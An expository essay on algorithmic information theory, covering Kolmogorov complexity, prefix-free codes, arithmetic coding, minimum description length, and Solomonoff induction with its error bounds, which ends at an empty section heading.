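# Compression and prediction as a model of machine induction, and what it implies for AI safety

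## Turing machines, description length and the problem of induction

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. It grew out of an attempt to formalise induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, by considering all the rules that fit the data so far and giving the most weight to those with short programs. This gives a model of an ideal learner with unlimited memory and computing time. People concerned with AI safety use the model because it describes a learner of unlimited ability without assuming a particular architecture. An argument about such a learner still holds when engineers replace one kind of network with another, but applying it to any real network requires evidence.

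### Why the data alone do not fix a prediction

Someone walking down a street passes houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Most people would expect the next to be 4, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that the numbers might be the primes (if 1 is counted as a prime), in which case the next is 5. Other rules also fit, such as the formula $n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$, which gives 1, 2 and 3 at the first three houses for every value of $c$ because the product is zero there. At the fourth house it gives $4 + 6c$, so a suitable $c$ produces any number. More houses would eliminate some of these rules, but a formula of the same kind can be built even after three hundred observations.

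Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each candidate rule by the probability that the rule gave to the data. Two rules that fit the data equally well get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same after the walk as before it. Any preference between them has to come from the prior, so anyone who now favours 4 over 5 already favoured the ordinary numbering before seeing any houses.

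Without a preference for some sequences over others, past data cannot inform a forecast. If every binary sequence of a given length is equally likely, then whatever the first million bits were, as many sequences continue with 0 as with 1, and the forecast stays at fifty-fifty even after a million zeros. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory generalise this result, showing that all learning algorithms perform equally badly when averaged over all possible data sets. Rathmanner and Hutter reject the theorems' premise that random data are as likely as structured data, arguing that the world plainly has a great deal of structure. That is hard to dispute, but it is itself an inductive judgement, and David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that any defence of induction from its past success is circular. The formal theory does not answer Hume's objection, but it makes the preference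 explicit so that one can work out what follows from it.

This preference is Occam's razor, the advice to keep the simplest theory consistent with the observations. An older maxim, from Epicurus, was to keep every consistent theory. On its own, that maxim makes a watch useless, because a dial showing one o'clock fits the theory that it is one o'clock and, equally well, the theory that it is three and the watch is two hours slow. One can follow both maxims by keeping all the consistent theories and giving the simpler ones more weight, but this needs a measure of simplicity that applies to any rule.

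### Machines, programs and K(x)

In 1936, Alan Turing defined precisely what "any rule" could mean. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the table specifies, for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next, or whether to halt. According to the Church–Turing thesis, whatever a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure, some Turing machine can calculate too. Nobody can prove the thesis, since "fixed procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to define it has led to the same class of functions.

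A Turing machine's table of instructions is finite, so we can write it as a string of bits and give it to another machine as input. A universal machine reads such a description, followed by the described machine's input, and simulates that machine's computation. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. In this setting, a program is a bit string that the universal machine runs, so every computable rule can be written as a program whose length we can measure in bits.

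Now fix one universal machine $U$ as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

The measure does not account for running time, so a program that needs a billion years counts the same as one of equal length that finishes immediately. Only time-limited variants distinguish between them.

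A program that amounts to "print 01, 500,000 times" can produce a million-bit string of alternating 0s and 1s. The count takes 19 bits, and the rest is a short instruction whose size does not depend on the count. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) states more generally that for very regular strings of $n$ bits, the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ grows only as the logarithm of $n$. The first million binary digits of π look like noise, but they also count as very regular because a short program can compute them.

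The other string records a million tosses of a fair coin. Programs are bit strings, so fewer than $2^m$ of them are shorter than $m$ bits, and each outputs at most one string. The fraction of million-bit strings that have a program more than $k$ bits shorter than themselves is therefore less than $2^{-k}$. For $k = 20$, that is less than one in a million. So almost every run of tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, and the best one can do is write the string out in full. Strings with a statistical bias fall between the two extremes. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten typically compress to about 469,000 bits, which is far fewer than a million but still proportional to the length.

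### Program lengths as probabilities

The natural way to turn simplicity into a prior is to give a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, so that a rule whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. But these weights don't add up to 1, as probabilities must. The $2^n$ strings of each length $n$ together weigh exactly 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that Solomonoff met this problem in his first report and patched it with an extra shrinking factor.

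Prefix-free programs are the cleaner repair. A set of bit strings is prefix-free if no member is the beginning of another. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives an example in which the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for the numbers 1 to 4. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, and a receiver can decode it from left to right without commas because the end of each code word is recognisable as soon as it arrives. But once 0 is a code word, no other code word can begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings.

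Kraft's inequality states the price exactly. If a prefix-free code has words of lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$, then

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1$$

Repeated tosses of a fair coin show why. If the results are written as 0s and 1s, the chance that the record begins with a particular code word of length $l$ is $2^{-l}$. The record cannot begin with two different code words, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free code forbids. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. In the small example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the maximum allowed. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists.

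The same reasoning applies to programs. If the reference machine reads its input one bit at a time, with no marker for the end, the program itself has to determine where it stops. The programs that halt then form a prefix-free set, and $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ is the probability that random coin tosses spell out $p$. These weights add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the machine never halts. The universal prior is built from weights of this kind. The definition of $K$ changes very little. A program that prints a string literally must now encode the string's length first, which adds roughly 40 bits for a million-bit string.

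### How much the choice of machine matters

$K$ seems to depend on an arbitrary choice, since a string may be easy to describe in one programming language and awkward in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

The proof puts a Lisp program that translates or simulates Java in front of the shortest Java program for $x$. The combination is a Lisp program for $x$, longer than the Java program by the length of the translator, which is the same for every $x$. Swapping the two languages gives the bound in the other direction.

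How reassuring this is depends on the size of $C$, which the theorem does not limit. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, one can build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, by wiring the string into the hardware. They exclude such machines as unnatural and propose that any two natural machines have short translators between them. But they also admit that judging whether a machine is natural requires an agreed reference machine, and that choosing the reference machine for its naturalness is circular. A difference of 100 bits between two machines can change a rule's prior weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$. A long enough record can overcome a fixed factor of that size, but three house numbers are too few, so the theorem by itself gives no reason to expect 4 rather than 5. For the same reason, Grünwald and Vitányi regard the theory as one about strings of growing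 length, and find little meaning in the statement that one particular string has complexity $b$.

### Why no program computes K

Running programs one at a time, in order of length, until one outputs $x$ can fail to find $K(x)$. The search gets stuck at the first program that runs forever, and no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. Running all the programs in parallel avoids this problem and produces shorter and shorter descriptions of $x$, eventually reaching the shortest. But we have no general way to tell when we have reached it, because a shorter program that is still running might later output $x$.

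No program can compute $K$, as an argument modelled on Berry's paradox about "the least number that cannot be described in less than twenty words" shows. Suppose such a program existed. Another program could then use it to search through the numbers in order and output the first whose complexity is at least $m$. Suppose this second program, including the first, takes 10,000 bits apart from the specification of $m$. Let $m$ be 20,000, which takes fewer than 30 further bits to specify. The output then has a complexity of at least 20,000 bits, yet a program of about 10,030 bits produced it, which is a contradiction. The argument does not depend on these figures, because $m$ grows much faster than the number of bits needed to write it down.

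Grünwald and Vitányi derive a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in a similar way. They show that a sound formal system can prove only finitely many strings to be random, where a random string has no description much shorter than the string itself. Failing to find a pattern in a string proves very little about whether it has one. In practice people use ordinary compressors such as gzip. The combined length of the compressed output and the decompressor gives an upper limit on $K$, but no lower limit. Capping the running time of programs removes the obstacle in principle, since one can then discard every program that exceeds the cap.

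### Entropy and the origins of the theory

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 also measures information in bits, and it is easy to mix up its central quantity with $K$. The entropy of a source that emits message $x$ with probability $P(x)$ is

$$H(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}$$

and it equals, to within one bit, the average message length under the best code for that source. Entropy belongs to the source, whereas $K$ belongs to a single string. If a fair coin happens to produce a million zeros, the best code for the coin still spends a million bits on them, because that outcome is as probable as any other, while $K$ is tiny. Conversely, a source that sends one of two long novels has an entropy of at most one bit, however complex both books are. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it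 to the information in a novel.

On average, $K$ is close to the entropy. For any source whose probabilities a program can compute, the expected value of $K$ is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most $K(P)$, the length of the shortest program for the probabilities, plus a constant. The figure for the biased coin follows from this, because the coin's entropy is 0.469 bits per toss and describing the coin adds very little. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) describes the agreement as unsurprising for ergodic sources, where a single long output shows the statistics of the whole source.

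Three people arrived at these ideas separately. Ray Solomonoff, who had studied physics and attended Rudolf Carnap's course on probability at Chicago, wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning. His 1960 report gave a sequence the probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest binary description has $n$ digits. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) developed several versions of the proposal, including one based on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine, but contained few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov, who was interested in randomness and information, published his definition of complexity in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin reached his own later in the decade. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's papers drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968. The complexity measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Vitányi writes in *A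 General System for Machine Learning* that for Solomonoff it was only "a side product of his approach to induction".

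## How prediction and compression convert into each other

The best code for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten uses 0.469 bits per toss on average, but a separate code word for each toss would take at least one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this limit by assigning a single code word to the whole message. It works with any predictor that gives probabilities for the next symbol, and better predictions produce a shorter code word.

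### From predictions to a code

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes the procedure for messages made of 0s and 1s. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The predictor gives the probability that the first symbol is 0, and the encoder divides the interval in that proportion, with the left part standing for 0 and the right part for 1. The encoder keeps the part for the symbol that occurs, then divides that part in the same way, using the predictor's probabilities for the second symbol given the first.

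Suppose the message is 010, and the predictor gave these three symbols probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 as they came up.

| Symbol | Probability it had | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.375 to 0.475 | 0.1 |

Each step multiplies the width by the probability of the symbol that occurred. The final width is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, which is the probability the predictor gave to the whole message.

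The encoder now needs a short binary string that identifies this interval. A string of $k$ bits, read as digits after a binary point, stands for all the numbers that begin with those digits, which fill a segment of width $2^{-k}$. The code word is 0110, because it covers the segment from 0.375 to 0.4375, which lies inside the final interval. No shorter string works, because strings of three bits or fewer cover segments at least 0.125 wide and the interval is only 0.1 wide.

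The decoder has the same predictor, so it can compute the same dividing points. The segment for 0110 lies to the left of 0.5, so the first symbol is 0. It lies to the right of the next dividing point, 0.375, so the second symbol is 1, and to the left of the last one, 0.475, so the third is 0. The decoder also needs a way to determine that the message ends after three symbols.

If the final interval has width $p$, the code word needs at most $\lceil \log_2(1/p) \rceil + 1$ bits. Segments of that many bits are at most half as wide as the interval. The first segment that starts inside the interval starts less than one segment's width from its left end, so it also finishes inside. For $p = 0.1$, the logarithm is 3.32, which rounds up to 4, so 5 bits are enough wherever the interval lies. In the example, the interval's position allowed a code word of only 4 bits.

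The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the $i$-th symbol that occurred. The right-hand side is the log loss. In the example it is 1 + 2 + 0.32 = 3.32 bits. The code word is never shorter than the log loss, because its segment has to fit inside the interval, and it is never more than 2 bits longer. Those 2 bits are a charge on the whole message, whether it has three symbols or a million. If one predictor's log loss on a message is more than 2 bits lower than another's, its code word is certain to be shorter.

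Poor predictions make the code longer without making it wrong. The three-bit example message has a four-bit code word because the predictor gave the message a probability of 0.1, less than the 0.125 a fair coin would give it. Decoding does require the encoder and decoder to compute exactly the same probabilities, since even a tiny discrepancy can shift a dividing point past the segment. Encoding also fails if the predictor gives zero probability to a symbol that then occurs, because there is no interval left to encode. One remedy is to average the predictor's probability for the whole message with that of a fair coin. This adds at most one bit to the log loss and limits the loss on a message of $n$ bits to $n+1$.

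For data from a source with probabilities $P$, a predictor with probabilities $Q$ needs on average

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

bits more than the entropy. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. Someone who takes the nine-in-ten coin for an eight-in-ten coin wastes 0.053 bits per toss, or about 53,000 bits over a million tosses.

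It is also very hard to do better than the true probabilities, even on a single message. The limit on compressing fair coin tosses extends to any source with known probabilities. The chance that the shortest program for a message is at least $s$ bits shorter than its log loss under those probabilities is at most $2^{-s}$.

Developers train language models to lower this same quantity, the log loss, on a large body of text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Goldberg and colleagues cite experiments that compressed text, images and audio by combining trained models with arithmetic coding.

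### From a code to predictions

A prefix-free code can also be converted into probabilities. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers $2^{-c(x)}$ sum to at most 1, where $c(x)$ is the length of the code word for message $x$. If the sum is less than 1, dividing each number by it gives probabilities that sum to 1, each larger than the original number. Goldberg and colleagues show that if the code's average length is within $\varepsilon$ bits of the entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting probabilities from the true ones is at most $\varepsilon$.

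To predict the next symbol, append each candidate to the data seen so far, compress the result and compare the lengths:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{2^{-c(xy)}}{\sum_z 2^{-c(xz)}}$$

Suppose the data followed by "a" compress to 1,000 bits and the data followed by "b" to 1,003. Three extra bits make "b" one-eighth as probable as "a", so if there are no other candidates, the forecast is 8/9 for "a" and 1/9 for "b".

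Real compressors give cruder forecasts. The program gzip writes whole bytes, so the probabilities it implies for two candidates are either equal or differ by a factor of at least 256. A good compression rate over a long file is also weak evidence about the quality of any one forecast. The divergence for a whole message is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so 100 wasted bits in a million symbols average a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. But all 100 could fall on a handful of symbols, where the forecasts would be very bad. Forecasting a long continuation in one go is harder still, because the number of candidates doubles with every bit, which matters a great deal under a time limit.

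A predictor made from a compressor can use only the regularities that the compressor exploits. The Lempel–Ziv methods, on which gzip builds, need no prior description of the source, and their code length per symbol is guaranteed to approach the best possible for any source whose statistics are stable and can be learned from one long sample. But the 1978 version achieves no lasting compression on the sequence made by writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another, even though a few lines of code can generate it. Forecasts of this sequence made from that compressor would therefore be hardly better than guesses.

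### Sending the model or learning it on the way

The log loss is the full cost of a message only if the receiver already has the predictor. Otherwise the sender has to get the model across somehow, and one way is a two-part code, which first describes a model and then describes the data with the help of that model. Jorma Rissanen turned this into a method of statistics in 1978 under the name minimum description length. Among the hypotheses $H$ under consideration, the method picks the one that minimises

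$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data $D$ given the hypothesis. In curve fitting, for instance, each further coefficient of a polynomial costs bits, and it earns its place only if it shortens the list of remaining errors by more than that. A polynomial through every point leaves no errors to list, but its coefficients take up about as much room as the points did. Rissanen's hypotheses are statistical models of a chosen kind, and one can compute their code lengths, unlike $K$.

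A record of 1,000 coin tosses with 510 heads takes 1,000 bits to encode under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and 999.7 bits under the hypothesis that heads has a probability of 0.51. The biased coin fits better, but the sender must also state the bias. Picking out one of the 1,001 possible numbers of heads takes about 10 bits, which brings the total to 1,009.7, so the fair coin gives the shorter description. Stating the bias less precisely would not change this, because the better fit saves only 0.3 bits. With 600 heads, encoding the tosses with the matching bias takes 971 bits and the total is 981, so the biased coin gives the shorter description by 19 bits.

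In a sequential code, the sender and receiver run the same learning procedure, so the sender doesn't need to transmit a model. The procedure forecasts each symbol from the earlier ones, and the sender encodes the symbol using that forecast before both sides update. For coin tosses, a simple procedure is Laplace's rule, which gives the next toss a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ of landing heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. The first forecast is one-half, and the early ones are often poor. The extra log loss from these early forecasts makes the code longer, so a procedure that learns from fewer examples gives a shorter code.

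On the record with 510 heads, Laplace's rule needs 1,004.4 bits, and on the one with 600 heads it needs 975.6. Both figures are about 5 bits below those of the two-part code. The two-part code is wasteful because each record has many possible descriptions, one for every bias that the sender could state, and only the shortest gets used. Laplace's rule is a Bayesian mixture of all the biases with equal prior weight. A mixture adds up the contributions of all its hypotheses, so with weights $w_i$ it gives the data a probability of

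$$\sum_i w_i P_i(x) \;\ge\; w_{\text{best}}\, P_{\text{best}}(x)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the log loss of the mixture is at most $\log_2(1/w_{\text{best}})$, the number of bits needed to name the best hypothesis, plus the log loss under that hypothesis. Apart from rounding, this sum is the length of the two-part code, so a mixture never does worse than the best two-part code built from the same weights. The two-part code uses extra bits, but it yields a single explicit model that people can examine.

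### Where the shortest program and the best forecast differ

The same comparison arises when the hypotheses are all the programs of the reference machine, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length. The universal predictor sums the weights of all the programs that fit the data, while the strictest reading of Occam's razor keeps only the shortest one. The sum is at least the shortest program's weight, and could be far larger if very many long programs fit the data and together outweigh the shortest.

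For programs that print a string and halt, this does not happen. According to the coding theorem,

$$K(x) = \log_2\frac{1}{m(x)} + O(1)$$

where $m(x)$ is the probability that the machine, fed with coin tosses, halts with output $x$, and $O(1)$ is an amount that stays within fixed limits for all strings. The proof, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) presents it, treats code words as blocks of memory and makes one short description out of many long ones. Run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight of those that have printed $x$. Each time the total reaches a higher power of two, $2^{-k}$, reserve a code word of $k+1$ bits for $x$. The code words reserved for $x$ then weigh no more than $m(x)$, so those for all strings satisfy Kraft's inequality, and one can hand them out as the requests come in without knowing what later requests will be. The shortest code word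 for $x$ is only about 2 bits longer than $\log_2(1/m(x))$, and a decoder for the whole scheme adds a constant.

Prediction uses a slightly different probability, the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$, because more data will follow. Programs that never halt, such as one that prints zeros forever, also contribute to this probability. The corresponding complexity is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. Leonid Levin conjectured that this length also agrees with the universal predictor's log loss to within a constant. Gács disproved the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). He showed that for any constant, there are strings for which the length exceeds the log loss by more than that constant.

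His proof describes a game of memory allocation. One player, User, makes growing requests for space to hold strings, and the other, Server, grants them in memory that it cannot reassign. Server must provide enough of each string's space in one piece, because only a single piece has a short address. The space for a longer string must also lie within the space for its beginning, and User can use this rule to leave Server with scattered fragments. In terms of programs, a string's weight is then spread over many long programs, and no single short program replaces them.

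The gap is small in bits, and negligible for someone who only wants to compress files. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, cites an upper bound of twice the logarithm of the shortest program's length, plus a constant, which is about 40 bits for a program of a million bits. For binary strings, Gács's lower bound grows extremely slowly with the length of the string. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, raised it to the order of the logarithm of the logarithm of the length, which is still only about 4 bits for a string of a million bits, leaving constants aside. On typical output from a computable source, the gap stops growing.

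A small error in code length can matter more for forecasts than for compression, because a forecast depends on the difference between two code lengths, and an error of one bit in that difference turns even odds into two to one. Hutter studied a predictor that scores each continuation by its shortest program alone. Program lengths are whole numbers, so for two possible symbols the odds are always a power of two, and the probability of the likelier symbol can only be 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the predictor's forecasts cannot converge to 3/4, however many tosses it is given.

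Even without noise, the shortest program can predict poorly. Hutter constructs a reference machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, while about $2^{64}$ other 64-bit programs each print a 1 after a different number of zeros. Suppose the data are all zeros. At every step, one of the programs still consistent with the data prints a 1 next, and it is as short as the program that prints zeros forever. A predictor that uses only the shortest programs therefore has a tie between 0 and 1 for about $10^{19}$ steps. The universal predictor counts all the programs consistent with the data, and nearly all of them print another 0. The probabilities it gives to a 1 add up to only about 44 over the whole run. The machine is only mildly contrived, since it can run programs for any ordinary machine after a 64-bit prefix. Hutter does not claim that the shortest-program predictor fails on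 sequences that occur in practice.

### Bits spent on noise

All the codes so far are lossless, meaning the decoder recovers every symbol exactly. Some critics of Solomonoff induction think this is the wrong standard for a learner. A video camera records random flicker in every pixel along with the scene, and a lossless code has to reproduce the flicker too. Random bits do not compress, so they can take up most of the file. This is why photographs take much more space as lossless PNGs than as JPEGs, which discard fine detail that viewers hardly notice. People also predict well with theories they know are approximations. On this view, a learner that accepts only hypotheses that fit the past perfectly will choose them for their fit to the noise, and so will predict badly.

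A two-part code separates the structure in the data from the noise. Suppose the data contain 1,000 random bits. A program that stores those bits is about 1,000 bits longer than one that treats them as coin tosses, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of about $2^{1000}$. The program that treats them as coin tosses gives the bits that occurred a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so the two programs have about equal weight once the data are seen. For every program that stores these bits and continues with a 0, a similar one continues with a 1, so together they give each value of the next random bit a probability of about one half.

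Approximate theories can be compared in the same way, because a theory together with a list of its errors reproduces the data exactly. A more accurate theory leaves smaller errors, which take fewer bits to write down. If it is 100 bits longer than a less accurate one but saves 0.07 bits on each observation, the total lengths are equal after about 1,430 observations. After another 95, the more accurate theory is a hundred times as probable as the other.

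*Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, gives a precise way to separate the regularity in a single string from the noise. A model can be a finite set that contains the string, such as the set of all records of a million coin tosses with 900,000 heads. Describing this set takes a few dozen bits, and picking out one record in it takes about 469,000 more. If the two descriptions together are about as long as the shortest program for the string, the set has captured all the string's regularity, and the bits that pick out the string are noise. Most strings have a simple set of this kind, but for rare exceptions the simplest adequate model is as complex as the string itself.

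This answers the overfitting objection, but "structure" here means anything that shortens the description, whether or not it matters to anyone. In a video file, the partly predictable texture of leaves along a road may account for millions of bits, while whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb may account for one or two. An ideal learner with unlimited resources would capture both, but a learner with limited capacity that minimises log loss may reduce its loss most by using most of that capacity to model the leaves.

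## Solomonoff's universal predictor and what it guarantees

Solomonoff induction averages the forecasts of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Its main theorem bounds its total error over an endless sequence, and the bound depends only on the complexity of the process that generates the data. Philosophers and computer scientists accept the theorem but disagree about how much of the problem of induction it solves.

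### Random programs and weighted environments

Feed the reference machine a string of fair coin tosses. The machine reads them one at a time and writes its output as it goes, without ever erasing a bit. The universal probability $M(x)$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The sum excludes programs that only append unused bits to another program in the sum. After data $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

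If we chose each bit of the output by tossing a coin, past data would be useless for predicting later bits. If we instead toss a coin for each bit of a program and then run it, outputs that short programs can print become much more likely. For example, if a 200-bit program prints 0101… forever, the output begins with a million alternating bits at least once in $2^{200}$ trials on average, compared with once in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for direct tosses. Lang derives the whole theory from this starting point in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, assuming only that some program computes the world and that we do not know which.

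The other definition is a Bayesian mixture. Its hypotheses are environments, each of which gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to every string $x$, and their weights come from the universal prior:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment $\nu$. The sum includes terms for a fair coin, a coin with a bias of 0.9 and the digits of π.

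No program can list exactly the environments whose probabilities are computable and add up to 1, because no program can determine in general which candidate programs will go on producing output forever. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous around 1970, therefore included programs that may stop producing output. For these, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no further bit arrives. Some writers interpret the shortfall as the probability that the universe ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards it as mainly a technical device and points out that one could encode the end of the universe in the data like anything else.

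The two definitions agree because of how a universal machine works. Every program that produces output begins with a description $q$ of some machine, followed by the bits which that machine reads. Once $q$ is fixed, the remaining coin tosses are random input to the machine, and its random output is an environment $\nu_q$. Adding up over all descriptions gives

$$M(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\text{length}(q)}\,\nu_q(x)$$

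This is already a mixture, and the equation is exact. It also shows how a sum over deterministic programs can represent chance, since a machine that copies its input to its output turns random program bits into fair coin tosses.

The weights in this mixture differ from $2^{-K(\nu)}$, since many descriptions can specify the same environment and their weights add up. Lang explains that no constant factor relates the two sets of weights in general, but the mixtures built from them agree up to a constant factor. $M$ is itself one of the environments on the list, so it appears in $\xi$ with some positive weight, and $\xi(x)$ is always at least that fraction of $M(x)$. Likewise, $\xi$ is on the list, so some description $q$ generates it, and $M(x)$ is always at least $2^{-\text{length}(q)}\,\xi(x)$. Two mixtures whose probabilities for whole strings agree up to a constant factor can still differ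 in a particular forecast, but the error bound applies to both, apart from an added constant.

### The error bound

Suppose that a computable environment $\mu$ generates the data. Like any Bayesian mixture, $\xi$ gives each string $x$ at least the amount that a single hypothesis contributes:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about log loss:

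$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} \le K(\mu)$$

The predictor's total log loss is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits higher than that of someone who knew the environment from the start. This bound holds for every string, including very unlikely ones, and does not grow with the length of the data.

A bound on the forecasts themselves takes two more steps. The expected excess log loss on a long string is the sum of the expected excesses at each symbol, and the excess at one symbol is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true forecast and the predictor's. A standard inequality then says that the squared differences between two forecasts, added up over the possible symbols, are at most $\ln 2$ times their divergence in bits. Summing over time gives Solomonoff's bound:

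$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the data before step $t$, $a$ runs over the symbols, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over data from $\mu$.

If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is 693, which limits the total over the entire infinite sequence. If a forecast gives a 1 a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5, it is off by 0.1 for both 1 and 0, and the two squared errors add 0.02 to the total. On average, there can be at most about 34,700 steps with errors of 0.1 or more, and at most 1,386 with errors of 0.5 or more. Because the total is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

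In a deterministic environment, the result limits how many mistakes the predictor can make. Each time it gives the wrong bit a probability of a half or more, it incurs at least one bit of log loss. The true environment has no log loss, so if its program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor can make at most 1,000 such mistakes. The derivation doesn't assume that the world's program came from coin tosses. As Lang notes, the bound would hold even if an adversary had chosen the program to make prediction hard.

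What the bound leaves open is when the errors occur. An environment can print zeros for a billion steps and then switch to the digits of π, and the bits that specify the switch are part of $K(\mu)$. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore also give a bound on errors still to come. With a slightly different measure of error, the expected total after $n$ symbols $x$ is at most

$$\big(K(\mu \mid x) + K(n)\big)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

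where $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for the environment when $x$ is available as extra input. Their example is an endless repetition of one complex image, whose shortest program has about a million bits. Before the first copy arrives, the bound is around 693,000. After it, "repeat what you have just seen" is a short program, and the bound on future errors is tiny. If the future is going to be very different from the past, $x$ is little help in describing $\mu$, and the bound stays almost as high as it was at the start.

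Rathmanner and Hutter work out the forecasts for the simplest case, a sequence of ones. After $n$ ones, the probability of a 0 is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, because a program that prints $n$ ones and then a 0 has to contain $n$. This probability does not fall smoothly as $n$ grows. The number 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 982,093, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to a 0 after a million ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this seems absurd, but reply that the probability is negligible in both cases and that an observer who has lost count would average out the peaks.

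Under Solomonoff's predictor, a universal law such as "all ravens are black" can also become nearly certain. By contrast, after 1,000 black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the next raven is black, but only about one in a thousand that the next million all are. As the number of future ravens grows without limit, the probability that all of them are black goes to zero, however many black ones we have seen. This happens because Laplace's rule spreads its prior evenly over all possible proportions, which leaves no weight on exactly 100 per cent. The universal prior gives "always black" a positive weight because it has a short program, and the probability of the law approaches 1 as black ravens accumulate.

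### Averaging against betting on one hypothesis

Scientists usually work with one theory at a time. A predictor could do the same by always following the shortest program that fits the data, but in the worst case it would make an enormous number of mistakes. Suppose the right program has 1,000 bits and all the hypotheses are deterministic. Each mistake eliminates the program in use, which had at most 1,000 bits and so a weight of at least $2^{-1000}$. The weights add up to at most 1, which allows as many as $2^{1000}$ mistakes, or about $10^{301}$.

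The mixture makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Each time it makes one, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that predicted the wrong bit, and those programs lose all their weight. The right program always keeps its weight of $2^{-1000}$, so the total cannot halve more than 1,000 times.

Hutter constructed a reference machine with roughly $2^{64}$ competing programs of equal length, which comes close to the worst case. On a sequence of zeros, a predictor that follows one shortest program and breaks every tie wrongly makes about $10^{19}$ mistakes.

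Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter studied the same question for random environments, using a predictor that picks the single best hypothesis at each step and adopts its probabilities. The predictor's forecasts converge, but the bound on their total squared error is proportional to $2^{K(\mu)}$, while the mixture's bound is proportional to $K(\mu)$. For any environment of realistic complexity, the single-hypothesis bound is too large to guarantee accurate forecasts within the lifetime of the universe. A single hypothesis may still predict well in practice, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

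### Changing the reference machine

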